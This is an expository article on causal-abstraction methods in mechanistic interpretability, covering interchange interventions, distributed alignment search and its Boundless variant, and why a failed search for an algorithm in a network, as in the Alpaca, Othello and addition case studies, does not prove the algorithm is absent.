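# Limits of searching for causal structure in neural networks: why a failed search does not prove absence

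## How a search for causal structure in a neural network works

A search for causal structure in a neural network tests whether the network reaches its answers by a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm that would solve the network's task, then looks for parts of the network that play the role of the algorithm's variables. The test is causal because the researcher changes those parts and observes the effect. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the network uses the algorithm. These searches are part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from the computations inside them. How to interpret a failed search depends on what the search does at each step.

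### Networks, algorithms and interventions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a calculation using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list per token at every layer. These lists are the network's internal states, also called hidden vectors or activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the list passed from layer to layer at one token position is called the residual stream. Alpaca, the main example below, is a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each of its internal states contains 4,096 numbers.

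Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every one of these numbers with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But a full record of the numbers does not explain the network to a human reader, who wants an account in terms of a few meaningful quantities.

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Papers also call it the high-level model or the algorithm. Researchers intervene on a causal model by setting a variable to a chosen value, ignoring that variable's own rule, and letting all the other rules run as before. A neural network is itself a very large causal model, with a variable for every number in every internal state, so researchers can intervene on both the network and the algorithm and compare the results.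 Causal abstraction holds between the two when matching interventions always give matching results.

Researchers use interventions, rather than just comparing answers, because different algorithms can give the same answers. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instructed Alpaca to say yes if an item's price lay between two dollar amounts and no otherwise. One algorithm for this task has two true-or-false variables, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and answers yes when both are true. Another finds the midpoint of the two bounds and answers yes when the price is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds. Both algorithms are always right, so researchers can't determine from Alpaca's answers which of them it uses, if it uses either.

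### One interchange intervention by hand

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the model on the base but sets one internal part to the value it takes on the source. The example below applies an interchange intervention to the two-variable price algorithm.

| Run | Bounds | Price | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
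| Base | 3.00 to 7.00 | 2.00 | false | true | No |
| Source | 4.00 to 9.00 | 9.50 | true | false | No |
| Base, with "above lower bound" from the source | 3.00 to 7.00 | 2.00 | true | true | Yes |

In the last row, the algorithm still works on the base question, with a price of 2.00. But "above lower bound" is now set to true, the value from the source, while "below upper bound" stays true, as it was on the base. Since both are true, the algorithm predicts yes.

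This is a demanding prediction because the answer to each question on its own is no. If Alpaca follows the algorithm and stores "above lower bound" in some part of its internal state, copying that part from the source run into the base run should flip its answer to yes. If the researcher copies a part that the network never uses, the answer stays no. It also stays no if the copied part carries both variables, because the source's value for "below upper bound", which is false, is copied too.

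The midpoint algorithm makes a different prediction for the same pair of questions. Its variable is the midpoint of the interval, which is 5.00 for the base question and 6.50 for the source question. After the swap, the base price of 2.00 is 4.50 away from the source midpoint. This is more than half the width of the base interval (2.00), so the algorithm predicts no. The intervention can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, even though they give the same answer to every ordinary question.

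A pair tests very little when base and source agree on the variable. The algorithm then predicts no change, so copying an idle part of the network passes the test as well as copying the right one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes two-digit addition, where the variable of interest is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source has no carry, so the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. With random pairs, the swap changes the predicted answer only about half the time, so half of the benchmark's data consists of pairs in which the swap must change the output.

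Researchers sum up many such tests in one number, the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{b\leftarrow s}=A_{b\leftarrow s}\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of $|D|$ pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$. $N_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on the base after the chosen part of its state has taken its value from the source. $A_{b\leftarrow s}$ is the algorithm's output on the base after the corresponding variable has taken its value from the source. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ, so IIA is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. An IIA of 1 means that they agreed every time. On a yes-or-no task, they can also agree by chance. Wu and colleagues put the floor for the two-variable price algorithm at about 0.50, the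 score they got when they swapped a randomly chosen part of the state.

### Distributed alignment search

The researcher wrote the algorithm and so knows its variables, but still has to find which part of the network to copy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure that later work follows: stating an algorithm, searching for an alignment between its variables and the network's internal states, and checking the alignment with interchange interventions. They searched candidate locations one by one. For BERT, an earlier language model, they tested 14 variables at each of 11 layers, running 154 sets of experiments that took more than an hour each on average.

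Cost was one drawback. The other was an assumption that each variable occupies neurons of its own, a neuron being one number in the internal state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two neurons in the middle:

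$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network answers true when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. If the base is "p false, q true" and the source is "p true, q true", the algorithm predicts true after p is swapped. The base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the network answers false. Copying the second neuron instead gives a sum of 0.94, and the network again answers false. It looks as though the network doesn't store p anywhere.

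But the two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20°. Rotating the states back by 20° gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, with p in the first coordinate and q in the second. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated forward again. For this state the network outputs true, as predicted. Because p is spread over both neurons, a researcher who tested only single neurons would have reported that it was absent.

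In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance, and the state has thousands of dimensions instead of two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, learns the rotation from data. Before starting, the researcher chooses a variable of the algorithm, a site in the network (a layer and a token position) and a number $k$ of dimensions that the variable may take up. The rotation begins at random, and training then repeats these steps over many pairs:

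1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the internal state at the site in each run.
2. Rotate both states.
3. Overwrite $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
4. Rotate the result back, put it in place of the base state, and let the remaining layers compute an output.
5. Compare this output with what the algorithm gives after the matching swap, and adjust the rotation a little to bring the two closer.

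For one variable, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_b + P_1\,R\,h_s\big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the internal states on the base and the source, and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the state that replaces $h_b$. $R$ is the rotation, an orthogonal matrix: it preserves lengths and angles, so it loses no information, and its inverse $R^{-1}$ undoes it. $P_1$ keeps the $k$ coordinates set aside for the variable and puts zero everywhere else, while $P_0$ keeps all the others. The $k$ coordinates span a subspace of the internal state, and the formula moves the source's content of that subspace into the base while leaving the rest of the base alone. A general name for $R$ is alignment map, meaning an invertible function that re-describes the internal state so that one part of the new description can stand for one variable.

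In step 5, DAS trains the rotation with the cross-entropy loss instead of IIA. IIA only counts agreements, and a slight turn of the rotation usually changes no answer, so gradient descent cannot use IIA to decide which way to turn. The cross-entropy loss falls smoothly as the network puts more probability on the answer that the algorithm predicts, which gives gradient descent a direction. Training changes only the rotation and leaves the network and the algorithm fixed, but for Alpaca the rotation alone is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or 16.8 million numbers. After training, the researcher computes IIA with the finished rotation. Each combination of layer and token position needs its own training run, and researchers often repeat the run from several random starting points because gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is not the best one.

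### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the researcher chooses $k$, the number of dimensions in the subspace. A subspace that is too small cannot hold the variable, and with one that is too large, the swap also transfers information that should not change. A thorough search of a 1,024-dimensional state would need a separate run for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Wu and colleagues note that in practice researchers try a handful of sizes and may miss real structure.

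Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. It places two movable boundaries, $c_1$ and $c_2$, on the numbered dimensions of the rotated state, and the variable gets the dimensions between them. At first the boundaries are soft. Dimension number $i$ has a weight

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_1}{\beta}\right)\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a "temperature" that controls how blurred the boundaries are. Instead of copying a dimension or leaving it, the method mixes source and base, with weight $M_i$ on the source and $1-M_i$ on the base. Say the boundaries stand at 100 and 300. With $\beta = 50$, dimension 290, just inside, has a weight of 0.54 and dimension 310, just outside, has 0.44. The difference is small, and moving a boundary slightly changes the output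 slightly, so gradient descent can tell in which direction to move it. Training gradually lowers $\beta$ towards zero. At $\beta = 1$ the same two dimensions already have weights of almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, which turns the mixture back into an ordinary swap.

The boundaries can also move together until nothing lies between them. Wu and colleagues treat these runs as failures, because the method has found no part of the state at that site with a significant causal role for the variable. Elsewhere in Alpaca, the boundaries stayed apart, and the two-variable price algorithm matched the network well.

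### Reading a variable out and swapping it

An older way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's internal state as input and tries to output the variable's value. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the state contains the information, but the network may not use it. Muratore and Mathis (2026) make the same distinction in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* between establishing that a property is present, which a probe can do, and establishing that the network uses it, which a causal claim requires.

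The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first forming x + y at one location and later adding z. The state at that location may happen to correlate with z, so a probe could read z from it. If we run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace the state at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The 6 has no effect, even if a probe could read it from the copied state, because the later layers take z from elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues also constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

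Like a probe, DAS learns from examples labelled with the help of a known variable. But training a probe improves the probe's own answers, while DAS trains a rotation to improve the agreement between the algorithm and the frozen network's answers after a swap. A variable that is in the state but does not influence the output therefore gives DAS no training signal.

### What researchers use now

Current methods derive from those of 2021 to 2023, and DAS is still the usual starting point. When Mueller and colleagues compared ways of locating a variable, DAS did best overall. One test searched the language model Llama-3.1 8B for a variable representing the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. DAS reached an average IIA of 77% across layers, compared with 66% for a method that picks out individual neurons and 46% for swapping the whole state. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues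 (2025) describe a follow-up competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Both entries for locating variables extended DAS and scored higher by adding nonlinear functions, which need further controls.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied Boundless DAS to open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families to study how they choose between "he", "she" and "they". Other work from 2026 fixes the subspace at a small size and learns only the directions that span it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this for arithmetic in Llama, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single direction in the residual stream. The rest of the rotation can be left out because everything outside the subspace comes from the base, whichever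 coordinates describe it.

Two recent proposals keep the swap but change other parts of the method. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that a middling IIA does not show where an algorithm fits and where it fails. They test inputs in pairs and sort them into groups within which swaps nearly always give the predicted result. Muratore and Mathis remove the need to write a complete algorithm, since IIA uses only the algorithm's output after the swap. The researcher instead lists the answers that a variable can produce and states which of them a swap should yield. For the multiple-choice task, the researcher supplies the four option labels and the rule that the source's position replaces the base's. On the MIB benchmark, this performs about as well as training with a full algorithm, given the same amount of data and training. The method still uses the DAS intervention,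 which copies a linear subspace from source to base.

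## What a successful search shows and what a failed one shows

The searches described above begin with an algorithm and then look for the place in the network that fits it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, calls this approach "what-then-where". It tests the claim that some site in the network has an alignment map for which swaps in the network agree with swaps in the algorithm. One example is enough to establish this claim, and a good score supplies it, but a bad score means only that this search did not produce one.

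### Why success and failure are not symmetric

Write $\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,R)$ for the interchange intervention accuracy of algorithm $A$ at site $s$ with alignment map $R$. Training at a site returns one map, $\hat R$, out of the class $C$ of maps that the method can learn, such as all rotations. Its score cannot exceed the best score in the class:

$$\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,\hat R)\;\le\;\max_{R\in C}\,\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,R)$$

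Every search yields a lower bound on the best available score. If the trained map scores 0.90, the best available score is at least 0.90, and no later search can change that. But if it scores 0.70, the best available score could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.00.

Two search methods can give very different results on the same network. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The network solved the task perfectly. The natural algorithm has two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and Geiger and colleagues looked for both in the network's first layer. A brute-force search that assigned windows of neurons to the variables reached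 an IIA of 0.60, where chance is about 0.50, while DAS reached 1.00.

A researcher who had stopped at 0.60 would have missed an algorithm that fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues also replaced the rotation that DAS had learned with the closest map that assigns whole neurons to variables, and this map scored 0.73. The brute-force search had therefore missed a better assignment of whole neurons, as well as the rotation, which it could not try.

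A successful search also leaves a learned rotation that other people can test. They can run new swaps with it and see whether it still works on inputs outside the training set. There is nothing comparable to examine after a failed search.

### The formal results behind a success

The mathematical support for a success comes from Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*. Their central notion is exact transformation, which holds between a network $L$ and an algorithm $H$ when

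$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ under consideration. $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take when the model runs, $\omega(i)$ is the intervention on the algorithm that matches $i$, and $\tau$ translates a full state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. In words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we get the same answer either way.

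They prove that re-describing a model through an invertible function, such as a rotation, always gives an exact transformation. The rotated description of a network is therefore causally equivalent to the original, which justifies treating a variable found in rotated coordinates as part of the network's own causal structure. Exact transformations can also be chained, so if grouping the rotated coordinates into the algorithm's variables is exact, the whole step from network to algorithm is too.

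IIA is a special case of approximate transformation, a graded version of the equation above. Wu and colleagues rely on these results when they write that an IIA of 100% would positively identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

Researchers can rarely check every swap. One worked example in *Causal Abstraction* uses a hierarchical equality task with three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, few enough for a computer to check them all. The price task given to Alpaca has many billions of possible pairs, and Wu and colleagues scored their final rotations on 1,000 held-out examples. For a score of 0.90 on 1,000 independent examples, the standard error from sampling is only about 0.01.

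The theory has no equivalent result for a failed search. Its definitions all hold relative to a stated alignment, and a single swap with the wrong result refutes exact abstraction under that alignment. But there are infinitely many rotations, and a swap that refutes one doesn't refute the others. Geiger and colleagues write that researchers can hold claims about networks to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification". That is right for a claim about a specific site and map, but no single experiment can refute the claim that some site and some map will work.

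### What "absent" means

Every network has some causal structure, so a search can only ask whether one particular algorithm is absent. Geiger and colleagues point out that any behaviour fits a causal model with two variables, an input and the output it causes, so some high-level model always fits perfectly.

Even then, the answer depends on which encodings count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a network as implementing an algorithm if some function from a chosen class re-describes the network's states so that each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of parts in the new description. If the class allows no re-description, each variable needs its own neurons, but if it includes rotations, variables may be spread over many neurons as long as the encoding is linear.

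If a search may use any function, the word "absent" has almost no use. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that every network then implements every algorithm, under a few minimal conditions such as the network solving the task. Most researchers who study language models allow only linear functions and assume, in Geiger and colleagues' words, that the relevant structure, "if it is present at all", can be found that way.

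A threshold is needed too, because networks trained on complicated tasks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. This gives the following definition. For a fixed set of input pairs, an algorithm $A$ is absent from a network relative to a class of maps $C$, a set of sites $S$ and a threshold $\eta$ if

$$\mathrm{IIA}(A,s,R)<\eta\quad\text{for every } s\in S \text{ and every } R\in C$$

The hierarchical equality experiment shows how much depends on each choice:

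| Algorithm's variables | Layer | Maps allowed | Best IIA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1 | Rotations, eight dimensions per variable | 1.00 |
| Whether each pair matches | 1 | Rotations, one dimension per variable | 0.88 |
| Whether each pair matches | 1 | Windows of whole neurons | 0.60 |
| Whether each pair matches | 3 | Rotations, eight dimensions per variable | 0.50 |
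| Identity of the first object | 1 | Rotations, eight dimensions per variable | 0.52 |

Suppose for now that these are the best scores available. With a threshold of 0.95, the natural algorithm counts as present in the first layer if a variable may take up eight dimensions, but not if it may take up only one. With a threshold of 0.85, it counts as present in both cases. It counts as absent from the third layer under either threshold. The algorithm in the last row, which stores the first object and does all the comparing in the final step, would also solve the task perfectly, but the search found no sign of it in the first layer.

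A report that an algorithm is "not in the network" omits all these choices. Two researchers who choose differently can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the algorithm is present.

### Four algorithms for Alpaca

The Alpaca study is a good test case because the same search produced both high and low scores. Wu and colleagues drew the price and the two bounds at random from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars. They kept the bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made errors outside that range and they needed a behaviour to explain. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would each answer every question correctly, and ran Boundless DAS for each.

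| Algorithm | What the search looks for | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, held together as one variable | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

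The best IIA is the highest score at any layer and token position the study examined. The random-rotation column gives the floor for each algorithm. This floor is higher for the last two algorithms because of how often their swaps change the correct answer.

Both boundary algorithms scored above Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than before. The high scores clustered around one token position near the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and around the final token in later layers. Scores in most other places were near the floor. At one of the high-scoring sites, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the two-variable algorithm's score from 0.83 to 0.53. The mid-point and bracket algorithms scored modestly above the floor everywhere.

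The researchers then tested whether the learned rotations kept working in new settings. They trained one for "left boundary" on questions about the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, where it scored 0.95. For the two-variable algorithm, the best score was 0.83, both when they put irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" in front of the instruction and when they asked Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A rotation that only exploited quirks of the training questions would probably have stopped working after these changes.

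The two successful algorithms can both be true of Alpaca at once, because "Left boundary" is the two-variable algorithm with one variable removed. *Causal Abstraction* calls this operation marginalisation, and it leaves the output rule to check the upper bound directly. Even a perfect score would therefore not single out one correct algorithm.

### What the two low scores license

Wu and colleagues call the midpoint and bracket algorithms "inaccurate hypotheses about Alpaca's processing". The scores support a narrower claim, that no rotation learned at the sites tested scored above 0.70 for the midpoint or 0.72 for the bracket.

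Alpaca could not have answered 85% of the questions correctly without using the two bounds, and the success of the boundary algorithms confirms that it compares the price with them. So the low bracket score cannot mean that Alpaca answers without using information about the interval. At most, it means that no examined site stores both bounds together in a linear subspace that a swap can move as a unit.

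We also can't infer from the two good matches that the other two algorithms are false. A network can compute more than one quantity on the way to an answer, and several high-level descriptions can fit it. The midpoint might contribute to the answer at another site, alongside the boundary checks.

The low scores also don't show that Alpaca partly uses these algorithms, although both are about 0.10 above their floors. Wu and colleagues ran the same method on a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and scores at some positions still reached 0.69. A score of about 0.70 is therefore poor evidence for or against Alpaca using an algorithm.

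Wu and colleagues write that a failure to find causal structure with Boundless DAS is "not a proof that such ...", for two reasons. The method searches a large space of possible encodings but not all of them, so it might miss variables that the network represents in a highly nonlinear way. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they think of. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues add that many algorithms would solve the price task and that they tried only some of them.

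They also expect that even a perfect search would find only partial agreement between Alpaca and the right algorithm, because their algorithms always give the correct answer and Alpaca does not.

### Six premises for "not found, therefore absent"

Someone who wants to conclude from a failed search that a network lacks a mechanism needs all of the following to be true:

1. **The algorithm was tested.** The researchers wrote down the algorithm that the network would be using, with the right variables. A search for the midpoint has no bearing on an algorithm that nobody proposed.
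2. **The site was examined.** The search covered the layer and token position where the network holds the variable.
3. **The encoding was within the map's reach.** Some map in the class would isolate the variable. In the two-neuron network described earlier, a search limited to single neurons could not have succeeded, however long it ran.
4. **Training would have found the map.** Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result, but all three runs could still miss a good rotation.
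5. **An intervention at one site would have shown an effect.** If another component can supply the same information, changing one copy may leave the answer as it was.
6. **The score would have been high.** With the right algorithm and the right map, IIA would have passed the threshold. A network that makes mistakes can fall short of it, because the algorithm predicts correct answers.

A failed search is evidence that either the mechanism is absent or at least one of the six premises is false, but it does not show which. A researcher who concludes that the mechanism is absent is assuming that all six premises are true.

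The relative claim defined above, that an algorithm is absent from the searched sites for rotations at a given threshold, requires only the premise that training would have found any good rotation. The unqualified claim that the network does not work this way requires the other premises too. For example, if a network stores a variable twice and can use either copy, swapping the value at any single site may not change its answer. A perfect search would then correctly report a low score, and the algorithm would be absent by the definition, even though the network still computes the variable.

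The Alpaca study supports some of these premises much better than others for the mid-point algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm. The boundary algorithms reached 0.86 and 0.90 in the same network, so Alpaca's mistakes alone do not limit every score to 0.70, and swaps at a single site can change its answers. But the boundary variables are true or false, while a midpoint can take hundreds of values. Finding the boundary variables therefore does not show that Alpaca would store a midpoint linearly, that it would do so at one of the examined sites, or that three training runs would have found it.

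## Algorithms and locations that the search never tried

Nobody can list all the algorithms that would solve a task. Wu and colleagues tested four for the price task, and it is easy to add a fifth, which subtracts the lower bound from the price, subtracts the price from the upper bound, multiplies the two differences, and answers no if the product is negative. It is always right because the product is negative exactly when the price lies outside the bounds. None of the four tested algorithms has this product as a variable, so we can't tell from their scores whether Alpaca computes it.

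*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about circuit discovery, the search for the components of a network that carry out a task. This limit matters more because networks in two well-studied cases seem not to use the algorithms that people think of first.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, one player places black discs on an 8 by 8 board and the other places white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only a list of moves, such as E3 or C5, and has to predict a legal next move. Even so, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

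Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty from the network's internal states. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the layer. Their error rates on a network with random weights were 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network had made little difference to their accuracy. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, had error rates as low as 1.7%. The researchers then altered the internal states until the nonlinear probe's output showed a flipped disc. The network's predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They concluded that the network uses a representation of the board that appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

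Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones:

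| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 75.0% is about what a probe would score if it could detect empty tiles but not the colour of discs. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that detected all of these and assigned a colour at random to every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

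A little algebra explains how the colour can be out of a linear probe's reach. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, so its colour is the product $mt$. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ but not their product. A linear probe then computes

$$w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

and needs a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Their results add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The two white cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both, although the state contains everything needed to work out the colour.

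A search with interchange interventions would run into the same problem if its variable were "this disc is black". Suppose the search found the subspace that holds "mine". Copying that subspace transfers the colour, as the algorithm predicts, when the same player is to move in the base and the source, but it transfers the opposite colour when different players are to move. With random pairs, about half of the swaps would go wrong, and the researcher might report that the network has no linear code for the board. A researcher who thought to sort the failures by whose turn it was could find the right variable.

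Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the linear code. When they added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer, the predicted moves changed as intended, with 0.10 errors per position compared with 2.72 without the change. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, because they let the same rule for legal moves apply to both players.

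Later work supports the linear code. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies with the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer. The linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learn the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labels, and that their board features are very similar.

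Finding the right labels still left part of the network unexplained. Nanda and colleagues found that it also linearly represents which discs the last move flipped, a variable they had not expected. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes need to read the whole board correctly. They suspect that the network has a second, simpler procedure for endgames, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves.

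The Othello researchers already had evidence from a nonlinear probe that the network encoded the colour of nearly every disc, so they knew a better hypothesis had something to explain. Most failed searches lack such evidence. When a search for a midpoint scores 0.70, for example, the researcher has no second result showing that a small change of variable would succeed.

### Adding numbers by rotation

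People add two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying a 1 if necessary, and adding the tens. A search for the carried 1, such as the one in the MIB benchmark, assumes that a network does the same. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives evidence that the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B use a very different method.

They began with the network's internal states instead of an algorithm. When they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, they found that parts of its state repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Another part grew roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore described the state for a number $a$ as a fixed linear function of nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and

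$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

For each value of $T$, the network represents the number as an angle on a circle, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix because circles combined with a line make a helix. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles.

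For example, 47 + 38 can be computed by adding angles on two circles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 47 is at 252° (the position of 7) and 38 is at 288° (the position of 8). The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles 169.2° and 136.8° add up to 306°, the position of 85. This method doesn't need the carry that written addition requires when 7 + 8 makes 15, because the angle on the small circle just goes past a full turn and the large circle already includes the extra ten.

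Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this method through GPT-J in four steps. The steps involve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that transform the state at one position.

1. The network represents $a$ and $b$ as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$.
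4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into a score for each possible answer.

To test the first step, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the state at that number's token with the fitted helix for the right number. The nine-number helix raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full state for the right number. A summary of the same size from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

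Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a network adds using circles, even though it also represents numbers along a straight line, because the circles protect against imprecision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number states almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$) and added numbers along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

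Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's addition errors to the last step, where answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also receive high scores. These errors could easily mislead someone looking for a carry, because 45.7% of the wrong answers are 10 too small, as they would be if the network had failed to carry. But failed carries should occur when the units digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the errors to occur in those cases.

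The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the whole algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices, though they suspect that it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$. The helix for $a+b$ also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1 8B, which may use other methods as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work that attributes arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons, and other work that found a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, in one-layer transformers. Researchers have thus proposed several quite different mechanisms for addition, and a failed search for a carried 1 would count against only one of them.

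### Layers, positions and training runs

Even with the right algorithm, a search can test the wrong locations. Wu and colleagues searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30). Skipping layers is a sensible way to save compute, because a variable written into the residual stream at layer 11 will often still be there at layer 15. But later layers can overwrite or transform it. In GPT-J, the MLPs build the helix for the sum within five layers, so a search of every fifth layer would examine that stage only once.

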